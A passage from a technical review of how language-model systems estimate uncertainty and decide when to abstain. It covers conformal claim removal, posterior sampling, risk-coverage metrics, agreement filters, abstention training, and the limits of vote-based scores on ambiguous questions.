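Passing the question to a person takes the most resources, and makes sense when an error could do serious harm, as with the allergies. The reviewer should see the question, the vote counts and the original responses. A reviewer without better information may do no better than the model. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which decisions didn't improve because people struggled with the same cases where the AI had low confidence.

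For the chemist, then, the system should search first. If that fails, it should give the decade and state that the year is uncertain.

### Removing the least supported claims

Giving the decade instead of the year makes an answer weaker but more likely to be true. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this idea to longer responses by deleting claims. A language model splits the response into separate claims, each claim gets a confidence score, and the software removes every claim that scores below a threshold.

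Suppose a response about the chemist contains these claims:

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 0.95 |
| Her birth was in the 1930s | 0.90 |
| She worked in Lyon | 0.70 |
| Her birth year was 1934 | 0.35 |
| She won a national prize | 0.20 |

A threshold of 0.6 keeps the first three claims, and a threshold of 0.92 keeps only the first. Anything above 0.95 leaves nothing.

The threshold comes from calibration responses whose claims someone has marked true or false. For each response, the software finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. With 99 such responses and a permitted error of 10%, it chooses a threshold high enough to remove every false claim from 90 of them. If the new question comes from the same source, the shortened response then has at most a 10% chance of containing a false claim. This limit applies to the whole response, so even one false claim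 among twenty counts as an error. As a result, long responses can lose many claims even when most are true.

Under conformal factuality, a response with no claims left counts as a success because it contains nothing false. A system can therefore have a very low error rate while returning mostly blanks or trivial remarks such as "she was a chemist". An empty set in the previous section counted as a miss, so a designer who switches between the two methods has to check how each one counts empty outputs.

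Deletion can also damage the text. If the software removes "She took a post in Lyon" but keeps "She met her husband there", the reader can't tell where "there" is. In a proof, removing one step can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. A language model can also rewrite what is left to repair the damage, but it can introduce new false claims.

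### Sampling with an option to abstain

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, avoid the damage by never editing a response. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample several complete responses and score each claim in them, assuming that the claims before it are correct.
2. Multiply the claim scores to get a score for the whole response. Five claims at 0.9 each give 0.59.
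3. Discard every response that scores below a calibrated threshold.
4. Return one of the remaining responses at random.

The result is a sample from the model's response distribution restricted to high-scoring responses. This restricted distribution is the "posterior" in the title. If no response passes, there is nothing to sample, so Emmenegger and colleagues add a fixed abstention reply that always passes. Before filtering, this reply has probability β and the model's own responses have a total probability of 1 − β.

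With 20 samples, the formula gives these probabilities of abstaining:

| Responses that pass | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 46% |
| 2 | 9% | 53% | 81% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a large β, the system sometimes discards good responses by abstaining even when all 20 pass. With a small β, if only a few responses pass on a hard question, the system will probably return one of them, even if they are wrong. Calibration compensates by choosing a stricter threshold where necessary, so β affects how useful the output is but not the permitted error rate. The guarantee is exact for a draw from the finite set of samples plus the abstention reply. For a draw from the model's full distribution, it holds only in the limit as the number of samples grows.

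Abstaining counts as factual here too, so the method limits the joint error rate but not selective risk.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.3-70B on biographies of 682 people and other subjects, and on 500 competition problems from MATH. They drew 20 responses per prompt, set β to 0.1, and compared the results with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's claim removal. They used GPT-4o to score the claims and GPT-5.4 to determine which were true.

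On the mathematics problems, claim removal left a great many solutions incomplete once the target for fully factual output reached about 60%, while posterior sampling lost fewer. Among the problems posterior sampling answered, the share with a complete solution and the right final answer rose as the target became stricter. This makes sense because a partial proof is rarely useful, and the method either returns a whole proof or declines to answer.

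The results for biographies were more mixed. At strict targets, GPT-5.4 rated a biography returned by posterior sampling as more complete and helpful than one trimmed by claim removal. But when the average included abstentions, claim removal scored higher, because the judge preferred a heavily cut biography to "I don't know who that is". The biographies that posterior sampling returned were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim. Claim removal cuts claims across all the questions, while posterior sampling leaves answers to the easy ones almost unchanged and abstains on the hard ones.

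No people rated the responses, and Emmenegger and colleagues acknowledge that users may not share the judge's preference for a trimmed biography over an abstention. Deleting the doubtful claims may well be the better choice for a biography, because each remaining fact can be useful on its own.

### OpenAI's guidance for its models

Developers also give their models general instructions about uncertainty. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

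The ranking doesn't assign scores to the outcomes, so it can't determine when a model should decline to answer. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. A hedged answer is then better than no answer when its chance of being right is above 56%, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one above 91%. Other scores in the same order would change both thresholds. The edition recommended more caution when an error could cause serious harm, which amounts to lowering the scores for wrong answers.

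The guidance called for everyday language such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" by default, without percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. A list of vote shares would have gone against this default. Giving a decade instead of a year would have fitted it well, since the guidance recommended round numbers and ranges. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, for example, it recommended "100-150" and advised against "127".

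The same edition discouraged a bare refusal when the model could do more. It marked "This question is too hard for me" as a violation when given as a reply to a hard math problem, but treated an account of failed attempts, with an offer to continue, as having only minor issues. It called for a web search when a user asked for the population of Paraguay. If a user asked about colleges in Rochester, the model was supposed to assume the city in New York and state that assumption, because correcting it would be less trouble for the user than answering a clarifying question. But if a user showed a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the model was supposed to ask for the name of the medicine, since a wrong guess could be dangerous.

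OpenAI has since revised the document. It added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values. One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also dropped much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

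### How people respond to doubt

Hedging helps only if it changes what people do with the answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check the information themselves, and first-person hedges made them rely less on wrong suggestions. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites a study in which hedging lowered people's confidence and their acceptance of the AI's answers without making them more accurate. Both effects can occur together if a hedge makes people distrust right and wrong answers alike, because they then avoid some errors but also reject some good advice. The model therefore needs to hedge mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, which again requires calibration.

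The form of the warning also affects how people use the answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for relations within a response, and for the whole response. People agreed with the AI more often because of the token display, and the relation display led them to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because it felt like a check in itself. Someone who adds vote shares to a list of answers should therefore test whether readers still look anything up.

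Leaving users to decide when an answer is too doubtful looks risky. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that giving people the option to consult an AI almost eliminated their own "I don't know" answers. This happened even in a test with 310 participants where the researchers had written all the AI's answers in advance and made them all wrong. The effect also persisted despite rewards for accuracy in an experiment where 812 people answered hard questions about films. These experiments used an AI that gives answers, so they don't show how people react when it declines. But they suggest that many users won't discard a weak answer if a system gives them one.

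## Measuring how much accuracy abstention buys

Declining a question prevents an error only if the system's answer would have been wrong; otherwise, the user loses a correct answer. To see which happens more often, an evaluator has to record and grade the answer the system would have given to every question, including those it declined.

Suppose a system takes a test of 100 questions, and its candidate answer to each is the one with the most votes:

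| Vote share of the leading answer | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The next table compares three policies. A right answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty of 1 or 3 points.

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers withheld | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
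|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 30% | 0 | 40 | −20 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 70% | 12.9% | 9 | **52** | 34 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 50% | 6% | 23 | 44 | **38** |

The best threshold is 0.5 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point and 0.8 when it is 3. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 6 wrong answers but also 14 right ones, so it raises the score only if the penalty is more than 14/6, or about 2.3 points. By the same reasoning, answering everything is best when the penalty is below 9/21, or about 0.43. Selective risk does not count the right answers withheld. It falls from 12.9% to 6% when the threshold rises to 0.8, but 23 of the 50 answers withheld at that threshold were right.

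### Scores that favour one extreme

Papers on abstention often report a single score, and the choice of score can decide which policy looks best. Overall accuracy, the fraction of all questions answered correctly, is 70% when the model answers everything, 61% with a threshold of 0.5 and 47% with a threshold of 0.8, so never abstaining looks best. The hallucination rate, here the same as the joint error rate, is 30%, 9% and 3% for the same three policies, so the strictest policy looks best. The strictest policy also looks best on accuracy among answered questions, which is 70%, 87% and 94%.

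*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the value each score gives to declining. Overall accuracy counts declining as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. Some papers subtract the hallucination rate from accuracy, which places declining halfway between a right and a wrong answer and is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Accuracy on answered questions ignores declined questions.

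A score can therefore improve just because the system declines more often. If it declined 30 of the 100 questions at random, the hallucination rate would fall from 30% to about 21%. But about 21 of the 30 withheld answers would have been right, and the selective risk would still be about 30%.

To compare how well two systems choose which questions to decline, an evaluator has to hold coverage constant. Suppose a second system answers 60 of the 100 questions and gets 54 right. Its selective risk is 10%, compared with 12.9% for the first system at a threshold of 0.5. If the first system also answered only 60 questions, it would keep the 50 with the highest vote shares and add 10 from the middle group, of which about 7 would be right. It would then also get about 54 right, so neither system is better at that coverage.

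### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows this comparison at every coverage level. The evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident, then calculates the selective risk for the first answer, the first two, and so on up to the full set. In the example, the selective risk is 6% at 50% coverage, 12.9% at 70% and 30% at 100%.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these selective risks, and lower is better. If the errors are spread evenly within each of the three groups, the example has an AURC of about 0.118. Random ranking would give 0.30, the error rate when the system answers everything. A perfect ranking, with all 70 right answers first, would still have an AURC of about 0.052 because the curve eventually includes the 30 wrong ones.

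AURC depends on both how accurate the answers are and how well the confidence scores rank them. A model that is wrong on 10% of questions has an AURC of 0.10 even with a random ranking, which is better than the 0.118 in the example. AURC is useful for choosing a whole system, but it can't show whether an improvement came from better answers or better abstention.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) adjusts for this. It divides the improvement over a random ranking by the largest improvement possible:

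PRR = (0.30 − 0.118) / (0.30 − 0.052) = 0.73.

A PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no better than random, and a negative value means worse than random. Some versions use the joint error rate instead of selective risk, which gives a PRR of 0.69 here. PRR figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

All these measures average over coverage levels that a particular user may never need. If a system has to answer at least 70% of questions, its error rate at 20% coverage is irrelevant, so comparing selective risk at 70% coverage and above makes more sense.

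### Agreement as a filter

Agreement can be a very good filter on real questions. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gave each problem once to each of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The most common answer became the panel's answer. The table compares answering every problem, answering only when all four models agreed, and answering when at least three did.

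| Test | Accuracy, all answered | Coverage, all four agree | Accuracy | Coverage, at least three agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 40.0% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 77.7% | 55.9% |
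| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 31.3% | 69.4% |

The first four tests cover mathematics, MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose on every test as the panel became stricter.

On the 500 problems in MATH-500, requiring a unanimous four votes withheld 75 answers, about 55 of which were right. Requiring three votes withheld only 29, about 14 of which were right. Moving from three votes to four therefore withholds about 5 more wrong answers and 41 more right ones, so requiring unanimity is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than about 8 points.

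The perfect scores on AIME, a competition for school students, come from few problems. The panel was unanimous on only 16 of the 60, and getting all 16 right is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 17%. Requiring only three votes added 11 right answers and no wrong ones.

On GPQA, accuracy was only about 77% even when all four models had to agree, the strictest threshold possible with four votes. The models were unanimous on 26 of the 198 questions, and 6 of those answers were wrong. Those 6 errors were 3% of all questions (the joint error rate) but 23% of the unanimous ones (the selective risk).

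Liu found that two of the six answers marked wrong were right but worded differently from the reference. With so few questions, correcting those two raises accuracy on unanimous answers from 77% to 85%. Grading may have affected the other results too, because 36.9% is far below the scores these models' developers report on GPQA.

On AIME 2024, Liu found that panels of different models gave more accurate answers than repeated samples from one model, but that agreement among repeated samples was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.10 to 0.13 higher, though this difference is uncertain because there were only 30 problems.

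### Repeated runs of an agent

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agreement between repeated runs of the same model. Mehta set up four models as agents that could search for documents, read them and decide when to answer. Each model ran ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. Mehta then used random groups of three runs to compare majority voting with answering only when all three agreed.

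| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, all three agree | Coverage, all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Majority voting barely improved accuracy. Abstaining when the runs disagreed raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the models, which answered 54% to 62% of the questions.

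With GPT-5, the filter declined about 45 of every 100 questions, though the majority answer would have been right on about 31 of them. Declining those questions improves the score only if a wrong answer loses more than about 2.4 points. Requiring five runs to agree raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.2% but cut its coverage to 48.1%.

For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter was hardly better than declining at random. The figures imply that the majority answer would have been right on about 70% of the questions it declined, compared with 73.4% of those it answered. The ten runs could reach the same answer through different sequences of actions, and variation in those sequences predicted Gemini's errors much better than variation in the answers did. Gemini was right 86.5% of the time when the runs used at most two different sequences, and 41.2% of the time when they used four or more.

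Agreement also predicted errors better than the models' own confidence ratings, given on a scale from 0 to 100, did. On 100 questions with three of the models, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while the ratings had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, which is about chance. Combining the two didn't help.

Mehta graded leniently, counting an answer as right if it contained the reference answer or the reference answer contained it. Under exact matching, Claude's accuracy was 43.6% instead of 81.5%. The link between consistent actions and accuracy held under both methods, but the 87% and 88% in the table apply only to lenient grading.

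### Ties among unanimous answers

Vote shares rank answers only coarsely. With ten samples, the leading answer's share can take at most ten values, and many questions may tie at the highest. An answer that the model gives with probability 0.95 wins all ten votes about 60% of the time, and one with probability 0.99 does so about 90% of the time, so the two often get the same vote share.

Suppose the sampled answers are unanimous for all 50 questions in the top group of the invented test. The system could answer fewer of these questions only by choosing at random which to skip, so its selective risk would stay at 6% on average. A user who needed an error rate of 2% couldn't get it by raising the threshold, even if the model had other information that identified the three wrong answers.

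Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, found this limit in multiple-choice questions about videos. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and used the vote share as a confidence score. They compared it with the margin from a single pass, which is the gap between the probabilities of the model's two leading options. As the system declined more questions, accuracy with the vote share levelled off at about 72%, because all the unanimous answers had the same score. The margin can take any value, so it could still rank those answers, and accuracy with it was up to 13 percentage points higher.

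Over the full range of coverage, the margin had a smaller advantage over the vote share. Its AUROC was 0.695, compared with 0.665 for the vote share, so neither was very good. The ten votes also came from reordering the options, not from random sampling. Ties are a problem with repeated samples too, but the gap between the two measures may be a different size.

Drawing more samples splits up the unanimous group. With 100 samples, an answer with a true share of 0.95 is unanimous less than 1% of the time, while one with a true share of 0.99 is unanimous about 37% of the time. Drawing 100 samples takes ten times as much computation as drawing 10, and it helps only if answers with a true share of 0.99 are right more often than those with 0.95. Ranking by vote share first and breaking ties with a second score takes less computation. The second score could be the margin, where the provider reveals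 the model's probabilities. It needs testing on the unanimous questions alone, because a score that does well overall may not help with them.

### How Bayes risk compares with other scores

When responses contain several answers, a system can rank questions by Bayes risk instead of the vote share of one leading answer. Tomov and colleagues compared Bayes risk with seven other scores. The table shows the average PRR for five of the eight scores, over the two Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3 models. The error measure is Hamming loss on MAQA and exact match on TriviaQA.

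| Score | MAQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of the answer sets | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Probability of the response text | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| The model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Bayes risk had the highest PRR for all four models on MAQA. It beat semantic entropy by between 0.04 and 0.10 for three of them, but for Qwen3-4B the PRRs were 0.78 for Bayes risk and 0.39 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the best score varied by model.

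Tomov and colleagues also tested translation, summaries, and questions whose answers are probability distributions. Averaged over the four models, Bayes risk ranked first on four of the five types of output, all except single answers. On translation, however, its PRR was only about 0.25 to 0.33, so ranking by Bayes risk achieved at most about a third of the possible improvement.

The result for summaries depends on how errors are measured. With the Hamming loss over the facts in each summary, Bayes risk had a PRR of 0.49 to 0.68, and no other score exceeded 0.35. With F1, another score did better than Bayes risk for three of the four models. Bayes risk seems to have an advantage when the evaluation uses the same loss as the risk calculation.

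These results concern the sets that the Bayes-optimal method returns. Tomov and colleagues report that Bayes risk also predicts errors in beam-search responses, but every PRR figure they give for beam search is identical to the corresponding figure for the Bayes-optimal sets. This is probably a copying error, because the two methods returned different answers with different losses, so the beam-search figures can't support the claim.

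### Filtering answers or training the model to decline

The methods so far filter a model's answers without changing the model. Developers can instead train a model to say "I don't know". One such method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1.

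Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with filtering at equal coverage. They separated two ways in which training can lower selective risk: the model may give better answers, or it may choose better which questions to decline. If r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything and c is coverage, then

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c.

A is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the fraction of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. A filter leaves the answers unchanged, so its A is zero.

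For the invented test with a threshold of 0.5, r₀ is 0.3, c is 0.7 and D is 21/30, or 0.7. The formula gives 0.429 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.129, the 12.9% in the table. If the system declined the same questions but training also corrected three of the nine remaining errors without making any correct answers wrong, A would be 3/70 and the selective risk would fall to 8.6%.

The experiment used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. These are the average values of D:

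| Method | Declined questions that the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Filter by the probability of the answer text | 59.5% |
| Filter by the model's own judgment of its answer | 74.8% |
| Filter by semantic entropy, ten samples | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy was about as good as TruthRL at identifying wrong answers. Both were far better than chance, though the margin is smaller than it looks from the 84% alone. The reported figures imply that the original models were wrong on about 55% of the questions, so declining at random would have given a D of about 55%. Filtering by the probability of the answer text was only slightly better than declining at random.

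TruthRL still had a lower selective risk, averaging 26.9% against 31.3% for filtering by semantic entropy. The difference came from better answers, with A averaging about 5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work also found that training a classifier to reject inputs could help mainly by making it a better classifier.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If most of TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train a model only to answer accurately and add a filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). Their training gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so the model learns to answer every question. The filter uses either semantic entropy or a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal numbers whether an answer is right.

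The table compares TAPS with three ways of training a model to abstain: TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO. R-Tuning trains a model on examples that end with a statement that the model is sure or unsure. UCPO is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the value of declining during training. Each row shows the average selective risk at the coverage of the trained model named in the first column.

| Trained to abstain | Its own selective risk | Semantic entropy, original model | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
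|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Filtering the original model's answers was already better than R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL was harder to beat. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for declining, TAPS with the probe had a selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, the average advantage was only 0.17 points.

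The 1.5-point advantage came entirely from one model. On Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, TAPS with the probe was about 5 points better than TruthRL. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse on average. The software that graded the answers disagreed with human labels on 9% of a sample, mostly by marking right answers wrong. These disagreements were about equally common for each kind of training, so they probably didn't favour TAPS. But an average difference of 1.5 points is small, and it is safer to conclude that the two approaches performed about equally well on short factual questions.

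Training for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination of model and dataset, but sometimes made confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training. AURC still improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and score, including many where the score had become worse at separating right from wrong answers, because the gain in accuracy outweighed that loss.

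### Changing coverage after training

A filter is easier to adjust than a model trained to abstain, even when its error rate is no lower. The designer can change the filter's threshold at any time, so the same model can answer 90% of questions for one user and 50% for another. A model trained to abstain has one coverage level for a given set of questions, and changing it usually means retraining.

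Retraining may not change coverage much either. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and declining to answer scores r, then answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 25%, 50% or 75% when r is −0.5, 0 or 0.5, so coverage should fall considerably as r rises. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model with each value of r, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

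In another test with Qwen2.5-7B, coverage stayed close to 100% with r at −1, dropped sharply at −0.9, and changed little at higher values. A model that judged its chances accurately would have declined at −0.9 only when it was less than 5% likely to be right. The training therefore taught the model to decline, but not at the confidence level the scores implied.

Adding a filter to a model trained to abstain can only lower coverage further, because when the model responds "I don't know", there is no candidate answer to restore. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a filter to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the combination's risk-coverage curve nearly matched that of TAPS. On the other two datasets, the combination was sometimes better at low coverage, while TAPS was better near the highest coverage TruthRL could reach.

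## When disagreement is not ignorance and agreement is not knowledge

The filters described so far decline a question when the sampled answers disagree and answer it when they agree. This can go wrong in two ways. A model may know several right answers and give a different one each time, so the system declines a question that the model could have answered. Or the model may repeat the same mistake in every response, and the system then returns a wrong answer with a vote share of 100%. (Unmerged paraphrases also look like disagreement, but better matching fixes those.)

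### Four right answers with 25% of the votes each

Suppose a user asks a model to name one of the Beatles, and 20 responses name John, Paul, George and Ringo five times each. Every response is right, but each name has a vote share of 25%, so the half-vote rule returns the empty set. The Bayes risk is 1 and the entropy is 1.39.

Now suppose the user asks which Beatle was the oldest. The model guesses, and again names each Beatle five times. The answer is Ringo, so 15 of the 20 responses are wrong. The vote shares, the Bayes risk and the entropy are the same as before, so a threshold on any of them gives the same result for both questions.

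The rule fails on the first question because it treats the response distribution as a belief about which answer set is correct. John's 25% would then be the chance that {John} is the correct set, but it is only how often the model picks John. Self-consistency would do better here because it returns one of the four names, all of which are certain to be acceptable.

Longer responses reduce the problem. If a model can produce K right answers and each response includes m of them at random, each answer has an expected vote share of m/K. With enough samples, the half-vote rule returns all K answers if each response includes more than half of them, and none if each includes fewer than half. For example, if each response named three of the four Beatles at random, each Beatle would have a vote share of about 75%.

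### Why the votes can't separate the two cases

Statisticians use the term aleatoric uncertainty for variation in the right answer itself, and epistemic uncertainty for what the model doesn't know. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both using p, the response distribution, and p*, the true distribution over answers:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

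The aleatoric part is H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution. The epistemic part is the KL divergence, Σ p* log(p*/p), which is 0 when the model's distribution p matches p* and grows when the model gives too little probability to right answers.

For both Beatles questions, the entropy and the KL divergence add up to 1.39. When any of the four names is correct, the true distribution is even over them, so the entropy is 1.39 and the KL divergence is 0. When only Ringo is correct, the entropy is 0 and the KL divergence is log(1/0.25), or 1.39, because the model gives Ringo a probability of 0.25. We can't tell from the model's responses whether the total comes from the entropy or the KL divergence.

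Tomov and colleagues prove that every score computed from the response distribution alone has this problem. For any such distribution over K answers, the true distribution could match it exactly or put all its probability on the model's least likely answer. The model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so in the second case the KL divergence is at least log K.

Scores based on agreement work much better when a question has exactly one right answer. If the entropy over four answers is 1.39, no answer, including the right one, has more than 25% of the probability. High dispersion therefore guarantees that the model can't answer such a question reliably.

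Low dispersion gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is overall. Suppose the leading answer has at least 95% of the probability on half of all questions. When that answer is wrong, the right answer has at most 5%, so the KL divergence is at least log 20, or about 3. If the KL divergence averages 0.3 over all questions, the model can be confidently wrong on at most a tenth of them, which is a fifth of the confident half. If it averages 1.5, every confident answer could be wrong.

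### How much the scores lose under ambiguity

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known distributions over right answers. They took questions from MAQA and from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, and counted how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer alongside the question's key words. An entailment model checked that the passages stated the relevant fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from other large text collections gave similar distributions.

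The next table shows how well five scores ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. TriviaQA has one right answer per question.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the response text | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
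| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Neural network reading the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting puts earlier answers into the prompt and checks whether they change the next one. Although it was designed for questions with several right answers, it did no better than the other uncertainty scores. The scores got worse as the true distribution of answers became more spread out, and on the most ambiguous questions, many of them gave higher uncertainty to the questions the model knew better. This makes sense because a model that knows all the right answers to such a question should vary its responses.

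These results don't show that the scores are nearly useless for spotting wrong answers, because the test measures how far a model is from Wikipedia's frequencies. Suppose a model answers the fire-triangle question with "oxygen" 98% of the time and "heat" and "fuel" 1% of the time each. All of its responses are right, but its KL divergence from the Wikipedia distribution is about 2.2, which is worse than the 1.39 for guessing among four Beatles. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach Wikipedia's frequencies even with unlimited data.

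In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used a measure closer to what users care about and found a smaller loss. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, another accepts any of several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacks a necessary detail. GPT-5 graded the responses, accepting any valid answer to the first two kinds of question but only a request for clarification on the third.

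Averaged over five models, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.59 on questions with one right answer and 0.43 on those with several. Its PRR was 0.44 when the researchers mixed the single-answer questions with the ones that lacked a detail. PRR fell similarly for all 16 scores they tested, but stayed well above zero, the value for random ranking. On questions with several right answers, the PRR of the model's own stated confidence fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.26.

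The two kinds of ambiguity had opposite effects on uncertainty scores. When a question had several right answers, correct responses got higher scores, so they looked more like errors. When a question lacked a detail, the models almost never asked for it. They usually chose one reading and answered consistently, so these answers had lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, expect the opposite, that an ambiguous question makes the responses vary. Their example is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", which could mean an anagram or dyslexia. But in their own data for Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated the ambiguous AmbigQA questions from the clear ones with an AUROC of only 0.54. So the sampled answers to an ambiguous question may differ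 or be unanimous, and the votes alone are a poor way to detect ambiguity.

### Asking for every answer at once

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. If the user asks for all four Beatles and all 20 responses list them, every name has a vote share of 100% and the Bayes risk is zero.

When Yang and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on MAQA, they asked models for complete lists of answers. They drew five responses per question and scored how much the responses agreed. Across five models and three kinds of task, agreement predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.787 on similar questions with one right answer. The models' stated confidence predicted correctness much less well, with AUROCs of 0.594 and 0.624 respectively, because it was mostly above 80 out of 100 whether the answers were right or wrong.

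This result is much better than the one in *The Illusion of Certainty*, although both used MAQA questions. The prompts explain part of the difference, since that study asked for one answer at a time. The measures also differed, because Yang and colleagues graded the answers without using Wikipedia's frequencies.

A system could use the list prompt only when the ordinary prompt produces an empty set. If the new responses agree on a list, each earlier response probably named only one item from it. The prompt should still allow a single answer, because a model that has to give several may fill the list with guesses. It may also help to ask for a complete list, since each response in the ocean example named only one ocean even though the question was in the plural.

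Listing the answers doesn't help when a question has too many right ones to list. Two responses to "Name some animals that live in the desert" could each name ten correct animals and have none in common. For such a question, the system should return one answer and check it separately.

### Asking for probabilities and averaging them

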